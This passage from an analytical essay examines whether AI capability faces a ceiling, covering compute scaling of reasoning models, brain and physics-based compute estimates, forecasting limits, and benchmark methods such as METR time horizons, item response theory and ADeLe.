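Ord's essay makes the most detailed case that growth in compute is about to become less useful. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%.

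The slope for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many factors of ten in compute. Ord puts the increase at 10,000x. His two percentages, taken exactly, give about 4,300x, but a later chart for o3 fits his figure slightly better, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% with a 10,000x increase.

He then converts this into jumps between GPT generations:

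1. One jump took about 100 times the pre-training compute.
2. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times as much inference has the same effect as 100 times as much training.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would have to grow 1,000,000-fold.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning has already grown about a millionfold without more than doubling the total cost of training, because it started from almost nothing. But once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. The launch material for Grok 4 suggested that xAI had reached that point. Another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity.

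The remaining option is inference, which costs money every time someone uses the model, while a developer pays for training once. In an early comparison, most of the gain from reasoning came from the model generating roughly 30 times as many tokens.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch accepts much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agrees that more inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning for tasks that more inference can solve. But reinforcement learning also makes possible some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, and comparing slopes on a single benchmark misses these.

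Epoch's main objection is that costs don't stay high. If a difficult job costs $50,000 when an AI first completes it, and costs fall tenfold each year, the same job costs $500 two years later. Epoch acknowledges that the fall may slow down, that models below a certain size probably cannot be good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models. The argument also applies only to a fixed level of capability. Someone who always wants the best available model keeps paying the high price, so Ord's point holds best at the frontier, where a ceiling on capability would apply.

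The second objection is that the slope is uncertain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, there are few data points, and the slope depends on the algorithm. Epoch cites an experiment in which accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If the slope in Ord's calculation doubled, the number of factors of ten would halve, and his 1,000,000x increase in compute would become 1,000x. At 4x growth a year, that would take five years instead of ten. Developers keep their figures on reinforcement learning confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which slope applies to current models.

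Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers evidence on whether inference is becoming unaffordable. Bills may rise because models use more compute on the same task, or because they take on larger tasks that would also cost more if a person did them. Redwood believes the second reason explains more of the recent increase. It looked at the longest tasks that frontier models complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. On these tasks, it reports, a model costs about 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

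A developer could therefore use about 33 times as much inference on each task before the model cost as much as the person. At the slope in OpenAI's chart, that would add about 45 percentage points to an AIME score. So inference can still increase considerably, though by less than the thousandfold increase that Ord equates with one more GPT-sized jump.

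## Estimating the remaining room from the brain and from physics

Shortages of chips, power and text limit what developers can build by about 2030. Estimating how far AI could go after that requires reference points that do not depend on the state of the industry. One is the human brain. If a computer can in principle do what a brain does, then machines can reach at least human-level performance, and the brain's resources are enough to do so. The other is physics, which sets a minimum energy for some computing operations.

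### The brain's budget

Erdil lists four resources that should be enough to build a neural network for any cognitive task that the brain can do:

1. 10^15 FLOP per second to run it.
2. 10^24 FLOP to train it.
3. A training algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes, and that a search could discover with much less than 10^45 FLOP.
4. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning.

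The first figure comes from counting synapses, the connections through which nerve cells (neurons) signal to each other. In an earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. He assumes that each synapse passes on 1 to 100 signals a second and that each signal is equivalent to about one multiplication and one addition. That gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100, a chip that AI developers use. The second figure is 10^15 FLOP per second multiplied by the billion seconds in a person's first 30 years.

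The most thorough study of the first figure is Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

| Method | Calculation | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals a second, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, simple model | 10^9 calculations a second, scaled up 10^3 to 10^6 times to the whole brain | 10^12 to 10^15 |
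| Retina, neural-network models | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP a second, scaled up the same way | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, middle estimate | 10^10 FLOP a second to classify images, times 100 to reach human quality, using 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain | 10^15 to 10^16 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first row. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts he reached may have favored low estimates.

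He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. The brain therefore doesn't show the minimum resources needed, nor does it limit what a machine with more resources could do.

Erdil's list leaves out memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, 50 times as much as a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. Carlsmith also sets memory aside, assuming that a computer has enough to keep its processors busy.

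The estimate of the algorithm's size comes from the human genome. The genome's 3 billion base pairs carry two bits each, for a total of 750 megabytes (Erdil's earlier essay gives 400). That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's 100 terabytes, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each synapse. It can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and experience has to supply the rest. People share a good part of the genome with plants, so not all of it concerns the brain, and the 100 megabytes is a judgement about how much does.

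### The odds of finding the algorithm

The 10^45 FLOP figure is an upper limit on the computation evolution used to find the brain's design. Erdil bases it on thermodynamic limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done, but he doesn't show the calculation.

Nobody knows how much of that search human researchers will have to repeat. Erdil therefore spreads the probability evenly in log space, so that each factor of ten between the computing work already spent and 10^45 is equally likely to be the one in which researchers succeed. He thinks that the total spent so far is between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP, and that it will grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which covers three factors of ten:

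probability of success = 3 / (45 − log₁₀ of the FLOP already spent)

This is 3/15, or 20%, starting from 10^30, and 3/19, or 16%, starting from 10^26. Erdil's figure of about 20% therefore uses the top of his range. He halves it to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The result depends on the even spread and hardly at all on the end points. Unlike evolution, researchers can learn from one another and from the brain, so someone might put half of the probability on the first five factors of ten, which gives 30% instead of 20%. The figure could also be lower, because much of the industry's computing work answers users' questions or trains a model whose design is already settled, and neither searches for a new algorithm. Erdil thinks the true probability is well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on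 training and inference. The calculation usefully shows that a small chance per factor of ten adds up, but its 10% mostly restates its assumptions.

### What large training runs say about algorithms

When Erdil published the budget in March 2025, he thought the algorithm was the only condition still unmet for most tasks. Frontier training runs had passed his estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, about two years earlier. Grok 4's training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times that estimate.

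This conclusion holds despite most of the uncertainty about the brain. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second implies that a lifetime's learning takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used five times the top of that range. The conclusion would be wrong only if the brain does far more computation than the range allows. At 10^21 FLOP per second, a lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP, which is more than the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

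So when a person still outperforms a model that had as much relevant data, the reason is probably not a lack of training compute. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for those tasks, and suspects that one advantage is sparsity, meaning that only a small part of the network is active at a time. An ordinary transformer with one parameter per synapse would have over a thousand times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but with 10^24 FLOP it could be trained on only 1.7 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Chinchilla's training text.

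Part of the extra compute goes toward breadth, since a language model learns more languages and professions than any one person, so the factor of 500 doesn't measure how much worse the algorithms are. Models already have the advantage over people on some tasks. Erdil mentions that many models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

### Objections to anchoring on biology

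Estimates like these have a poor record of predicting dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be as fast. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but nobody had built human-level AI.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt. She used several biological reference points to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", and then projected when a developer could afford it. According to *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

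Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison fails because computers use energy too differently from brains, and he argues that they use computation just as differently. He adds that the compute needed to build an AI depends on how much people know about building one, and nobody has a graph of that relationship.

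The argument about watts counts against a forecast of when AI will arrive, but the brain still shows that some physical system can produce human-level thought on 20 watts. It doesn't show that 20 watts is necessary, or that supplying 20 watts will produce such thought. Yudkowsky accepts that human-level AI is possible because brains already think at that level. He even expects that a skilled builder could match the brain with fewer operations, because a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can run a billion sequential steps in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible, as the results on circuit depth showed for transformers.

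Defenders of Cotra's method reply that it gives a soft upper bound, because by the time developers can afford the expensive route, they will have found either that route or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the expensive route works at all. He suspected that the GPT architecture, scaled up and trained with 2021 methods, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

Five years on, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that the biological reference points look reasonable. Cotra's forecast date was wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute (computing work multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Covering the twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in her model takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

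Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early network, fell 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, while the estimate in the retrospective is 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

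Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast depended on a quantity the forecaster knew little about. But he had doubted the method's assumption that growth in knowledge could be measured as a multiplier on compute, and that assumption turned out to be correct.

### Moravec's paradox as a forecast

Moravec also observed that computers could play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that it arises because the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement encode a billion years of evolutionary experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

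Erdil uses the observation to forecast which tasks AI will do first. He expects a task to be among them if evolution has had little time or reason to improve people's ability at it, and if an AI can train on much more data than a person ever sees. As a rough measure of the first condition, he suggests comparing the best people with the median person after the same amount of training, because selection leaves little variation in an ability that matters for survival. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup, for example, so people think of it as easy, while mathematical talent varies enormously.

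In December 2024 this led him to expect early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and music, and parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later.

Narayanan (2026) argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. Researchers seldom discuss either group. They mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and among those the paradox is bound to look true.

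This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever people find hard is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's version, which uses evolutionary age and data to predict the order in which AI will master tasks, and makes no claim about all tasks. Computer vision is a more serious problem for him. Recognising objects is an old and heavily selected skill, yet AI's performance on it jumped around 2012, years before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil could reply that vision researchers had plenty of labelled photographs. But if he can explain away every exception by pointing to plentiful data, the theory rules out very little. To test it, someone would have to score a list of tasks on evolutionary age and data in advance, then record the order in which AI masters them.

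Narayanan proposes another distinction, between closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and open ones, such as law. An AI can play millions of chess games and find out immediately who won each one, but there is no quick and accurate way to grade millions of legal arguments. This distinction matches reinforcement learning's need for tasks that a program can check.

Neither dividing line places a ceiling on AI. Brains perform surgery as well as algebra, so the existence proof covers both.

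### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics limits computation through Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) applies to the brain. The principle states that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The derivation is short:

1. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold 0 or 1. Afterwards it is in one known state, whatever it held before.
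2. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. At temperature T, that gain requires heat of at least kT ln 2.
5. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

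One joule is therefore enough energy for at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this down to 3 × 10^20 and converts it into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers has 16 input bits and 8 output bits, so it erases 8. Forethought assumes 10 erasures per FLOP to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule.

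By the same calculation, a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. That is about five times as many as those chips get, but 600,000 times fewer than the limit. Yudkowsky gives a similar estimate of the brain's distance from the limit, a factor of half a million.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, but it limits computation only to the extent that computing requires erasing bits. Carlsmith notes that a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in theory carry out arbitrarily complicated computations with few erasures. The assumption of 10 erasures per FLOP also applies to conventional arithmetic, which an AI doesn't have to use.

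### Forethought's estimate of headroom

Forethought uses the limit in a broader estimate of how many more orders of magnitude effective compute could grow. It calls the result a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match the brain's training efficiency, then 4 to 10 to surpass it | about 12 |
| Chips | From 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | about 6 |
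| Chip production on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply | about 5 |
| Chip production in space | A further billion times the energy, from capturing all the sun's output | about 9 more |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all of the sun's energy.

Software contributes the largest share of the Earth total and has the weakest support. The first 5 orders of magnitude come from comparing a human lifetime, at 10^24 FLOP, with a future model that Forethought called GPT-6 and expected to need 10^29 FLOP. Forethought extrapolated the second figure from earlier GPT models. The comparison also assumes that the future model's abilities would be comparable to a person's. If a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 were comparable, the gap would be 2.7 orders instead of 5. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's compute could move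 the figure by another 2 orders in either direction.

The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are guesses about how far software could surpass the brain. Forethought gives sensible reasons to expect such gains: people spend little of their lives in focused study, brains have to grow from cells, and evolution searches blindly. But these reasons don't determine how large the gains would be. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a researcher behind the estimate explains that it came from asking various people to guess the size of the gains, and calls such limits "especially speculative".

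The chip estimate is the firmest because both of its end points rest on physics or measurement, except for the number of erasures per FLOP. But designers do not know how to achieve most of this improvement. Forethought expects the current kind of chip to provide only about 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude.

AI used an estimated 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so a hundredfold rise in production would take its share to between 10% and 30%. The 3,000-fold increase in energy is far more extreme. People use about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would be more than half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground. That is a limit on what the planet could supply, and it ignores the need for farmland and whether people would agree to it. Forethought acknowledges that it leaves out human constraints, and that diminishing returns or regulation could stop progress much earlier.

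Adding up the rows also assumes that the gains multiply. A software improvement would have to work as well with 10^11 times today's computing power as it does now, and nobody can test whether it would.

### Why headroom is not a level of ability

If all 23 orders of magnitude are available, there is room for 11 or 12 more jumps in pre-training compute of the size that separated successive GPT generations, which was about two orders each. But only three such jumps separate GPT-1 from GPT-4, and we can infer little from them about the effect of the tenth.

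Scaling laws don't help estimate capability across so many orders of magnitude of compute. Under the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the irreducible level, if text is unlimited. Chinchilla's loss was 0.23 above that level. Twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would shrink the gap to 0.003, so the remaining 11 could lower the loss by at most that much. Like the loss floor calculated from the supply of text, this figure doesn't show which tasks a model could do.

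Forethought's figures are a reason to reject the claim that physics will stop AI near its present level. They can't be used to predict what a system at the top of their range could do, because the links between effective compute and success at particular tasks have been measured only up to the levels developers have already reached.

### What computing power cannot predict

On some tasks, the limit on performance stays low however much compute a system has, because the information it needs is missing. The standard example is forecasting a chaotic system. Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so the forecast fails after a time that depends on the precision of the initial measurements.

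A simple process shows the effect exactly. It starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping any whole-number part. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Suppose a forecaster knows the first 50 binary digits of a randomly chosen starting number and has to say whether the number will be above or below one half after a given number of steps. The answer depends only on the digit that is then in first place, so the forecaster can be right every time up to step 49. From step 50 on, the best possible accuracy is 50%, however fast the computer.

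Better measurement helps, but slowly. If errors double every t days, the forecast lasts for

t × log₂(largest acceptable error / error in the first measurement)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the first measurement is accurate to 0.1 degrees, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 degrees. The error can then double five times, which takes ten days. Measuring 1,000 times as precisely adds only 20 days. Even a 10^23-fold improvement, equal to all the headroom Forethought estimates on Earth, would add only about five months, and no instrument could come near that precision.

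The limit applies to people and machines alike, but it doesn't prevent them from predicting averages. The doubling rule puts the number above one half in about half of all steps, and climate is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Many forecasts also fall well short of the limit because of poor models or too little computing power, and a better forecasting system could improve them. Anyone who claims that no AI could predict some event has to state how fast errors grow in what is being predicted, how precisely its starting state can be measured, and how much error is acceptable. Nobody has established how fast errors grow in predicting wars or elections.

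It can also sometimes be possible to control a system that can't be predicted. In the doubling rule, someone who can read the current number and nudge it slightly at each step can keep it near a chosen path indefinitely, because each correction comes before the error grows large.

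## Placing tasks on a scale of difficulty

A task-based estimate of a ceiling requires a measure of how hard each task is. That measure shouldn't be based on whether current models fail the task. Otherwise "models fail at hard tasks" is true by definition, and the failures don't help predict whether the next model will succeed.

Researchers have also built difficulty scales by using the time people need for each task, estimating difficulty and ability together from a large table of results, or having a rater read each task and judge which abilities it requires.

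### Human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

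1. Paid professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's results: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).
4. The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

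Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted constants. The left-hand side is the log odds of success, which are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. The slope b is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The calculation doesn't include the model's working time, and METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

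On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points fix the whole curve:

1. 289 / 27 = 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
2. The log odds fall by 1.39 over 3.42 doublings, so b is about 0.41.
3. Getting from 50% to 99% takes 4.60 / 0.41, or roughly 11.3 doublings.
4. Halving 289 minutes 11.3 times leaves about seven seconds.

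Taken literally, this means nobody should rely on Opus 4.5 for any task that takes a person longer than seven seconds. The same calculation for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, shows why the figure deserves little trust. The GPT-5 horizons are METR's, as reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
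| Slope per doubling | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 99% horizon, extrapolated | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 has a longer time horizon than GPT-5 at 50% success and a slightly longer one at 80%, yet its extrapolated 99% horizon is a quarter as long. That difference comes entirely from the slope, not from any observation at 99%, and the slope depends on where the 80% point happened to fall. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon had been 53 minutes instead of 27, its slope would have matched GPT-5's and its 99% horizon would have been about a minute.

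The difference in slope between models may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that a single slope for all models predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If the marking program rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, no model can score above 98%, so no 99% horizon exists. The fitted curve can't show such a cap, because it always approaches 100% as tasks get shorter.

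The 50% is also an average across tasks, many of which a model always completes or always fails. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% they would expect if only human time mattered and the runs were independent. So human time doesn't account for much of what makes a task hard for a given model. Someone looking for a limit will learn more from the tasks that a model fails every time than from its horizon.

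### How good the human times are

The professionals METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average, but no prior familiarity with the specific task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. He also considers the tasks contrived, because a program can mark all of them, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few.

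An error that affects all the human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the rate of growth. If experts really need half as long for every task, for example, every horizon halves, and a ceiling stated in hours would be wrong by a factor of two. Errors that vary with the length of the task are worse because they distort the trend, and METR's data probably contain some. METR has no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long tasks rely on such estimates more often than the short ones.

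Even with perfect timings, equal steps in time would not be equal steps in difficulty. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the relationship may not hold for longer ones.

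The growth of horizons over time also does not show where they will level off. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, but decided against it because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data from the early part of such a curve can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Fitting difficulty and ability together

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods that examiners developed for school and aptitude tests. It doesn't need anyone to time the tasks. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

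log odds of success = ability − difficulty

The fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once. This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model B scores 50% on benchmark X, model A scores 73% on X and 27% on benchmark Y, and model C scores 50% on Y.

1. Set the difficulty of X to 0. Model B has even odds on X, so its ability is also 0.
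2. A score of 73% means log odds of 1, so A's ability is 1.
3. A score of 27% means log odds of −1, so Y has a difficulty of 2.
4. Model C has even odds on Y, so its ability is 2.

The model now predicts that B would score 12% on Y and that C would score 88% on X, although neither took the test in question. These predictions can be wrong, and comparing them with real results is a good check on whether one number per AI model is enough.

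*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to put many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI applies it to current results in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic work (tasks that take many actions with tools), knowledge and writing. Gringras and Salahshoor explain that Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 of the Celsius scale, and adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

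The index has no maximum score and can keep rising as long as someone supplies harder benchmarks. No score on it means "does every task" or "matches a person", so the index doesn't directly give a ceiling on AI capability.

The index has no absolute unit either, because a point is defined as a twentieth of the distance between two particular models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every measure of AI capability lacks such a unit. Benchmarks may show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, and claims that progress is speeding up or stalling need a scale on which each step means the same amount. The index is still useful, because a 10-point gain corresponds to a definite change in the odds of success on the benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. Separate measurements are needed to show what that gain means for other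 work.

Epoch AI made one such measurement by testing six models on tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

A difficulty scale fitted to model scores also can't place tasks that no model can do, which is a bigger problem for judging limits. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, however high the estimate already is. The results show only that the benchmark is too hard for these models. Without a further assumption, the fit gives the same answer whether the benchmark is just out of reach or impossible. Measuring difficulty by human completion time avoids this problem, because researchers can time people on tasks that every model fails.

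Human time and statistical scaling can agree closely where both apply. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities on METR's tasks and rescaled them to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical. They suspect that METR's method may in effect measure the same ability as their statistical scaling and express it in hours. That would make the ordering and trend in METR's chart more trustworthy than the hours.

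### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a method called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. ADeLe describes a task's difficulty with a profile, because a single number doesn't show why the task is hard. It uses 18 rubrics, each describing what a task looks like at successive levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what other people think.

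People wrote the rubrics, but a language model rates the questions. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o reads each question with a rubric and gives it a level from 0 to 5. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers, for example, might get a high level for quantitative reasoning and 0 for social knowledge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

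Running a model on these questions gives its ability profile. For each demand, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of the question and find the level where it succeeds half the time. This is the same idea as METR's 50% horizon, with a separate scale for each ability. To predict the result on a new question, they rate the question and feed the ratings to a program trained on the model's earlier successes and failures.

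Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that these predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure needs to be compared with each model's success rate, since always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. Stronger evidence is that predictors using the ratings beat those using the question's text without rubrics, and by the most on tasks and benchmarks they had not seen. This advantage matters because a task-based estimate usually concerns a task that nobody has tested.

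The ratings also explain some of the disagreement about whether AI can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the contradictory claims come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. A model with a 50% chance of success at level 3 will do well on a level 2 reasoning test and badly on a level 4 test. One team can then conclude that the model reasons and another that it doesn't, even though both report their results honestly.

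Some benchmarks also test abilities their makers didn't intend to test. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of a Civil Service Examination benchmark that was meant to test logical reasoning but also requires specialist knowledge and a sense of what one does and doesn't know, so a low score is weak evidence of a limit on reasoning. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, has only questions of medium difficulty, so it can't show where a model's ability starts or ends.

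If GPT-4o, the rater, misjudges what a question requires, the error goes into every profile. Such errors are most likely on questions beyond its own ability. The rubrics also describe demands that people recognise. None of the rubrics that *Scales++* lists covers how a number splits into tokens, though Ni's example of 12345 and 12346 suggests that this can matter to a language model.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

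A pocket calculator is the simplest example of how a task's difficulty for people can differ from its difficulty for a machine. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products. At five seconds each, that is about seven minutes' work, and two eighteen-digit numbers would take 27 minutes. A calculator with a long enough display gets both right instantly, every time, but it can't summarise even a very short letter. Its success at multiplication doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises, so it has no time horizon for multiplication.

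Language models are also uneven, though less extreme. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, are hard for AI, while AI quickly does others that would take people an extremely long time. METR extended its measure to areas such as self-driving and using a computer in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but their absolute levels were very different. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

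In some areas, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's results on understanding video and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that covered a broad range of job tasks. A time horizon means little in such an area, so it is worth first plotting success against human time to see whether success falls as tasks get longer.

Records from inside AI companies show how much an agent's success depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. In October, the estimated rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

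Those two figures are enough to estimate a rough horizon. With each band placed at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the log odds of success are −0.16 and −0.62. They fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length, a slope close to Opus 4.5's, and the line crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. Naam uses the stricter 80% standard and estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

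METR's suite and the company records sample different work, which is a better reading of their disagreement than Naam's conclusion that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, while researchers give their agents whatever work comes up. The hours at OpenAI are also estimates, whereas METR timed people who were new to a task. METR's figure is suitable as a ceiling for software tasks with clear tests, and a ceiling for research assistance should stay close to the company records.

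### Running out of hard tasks

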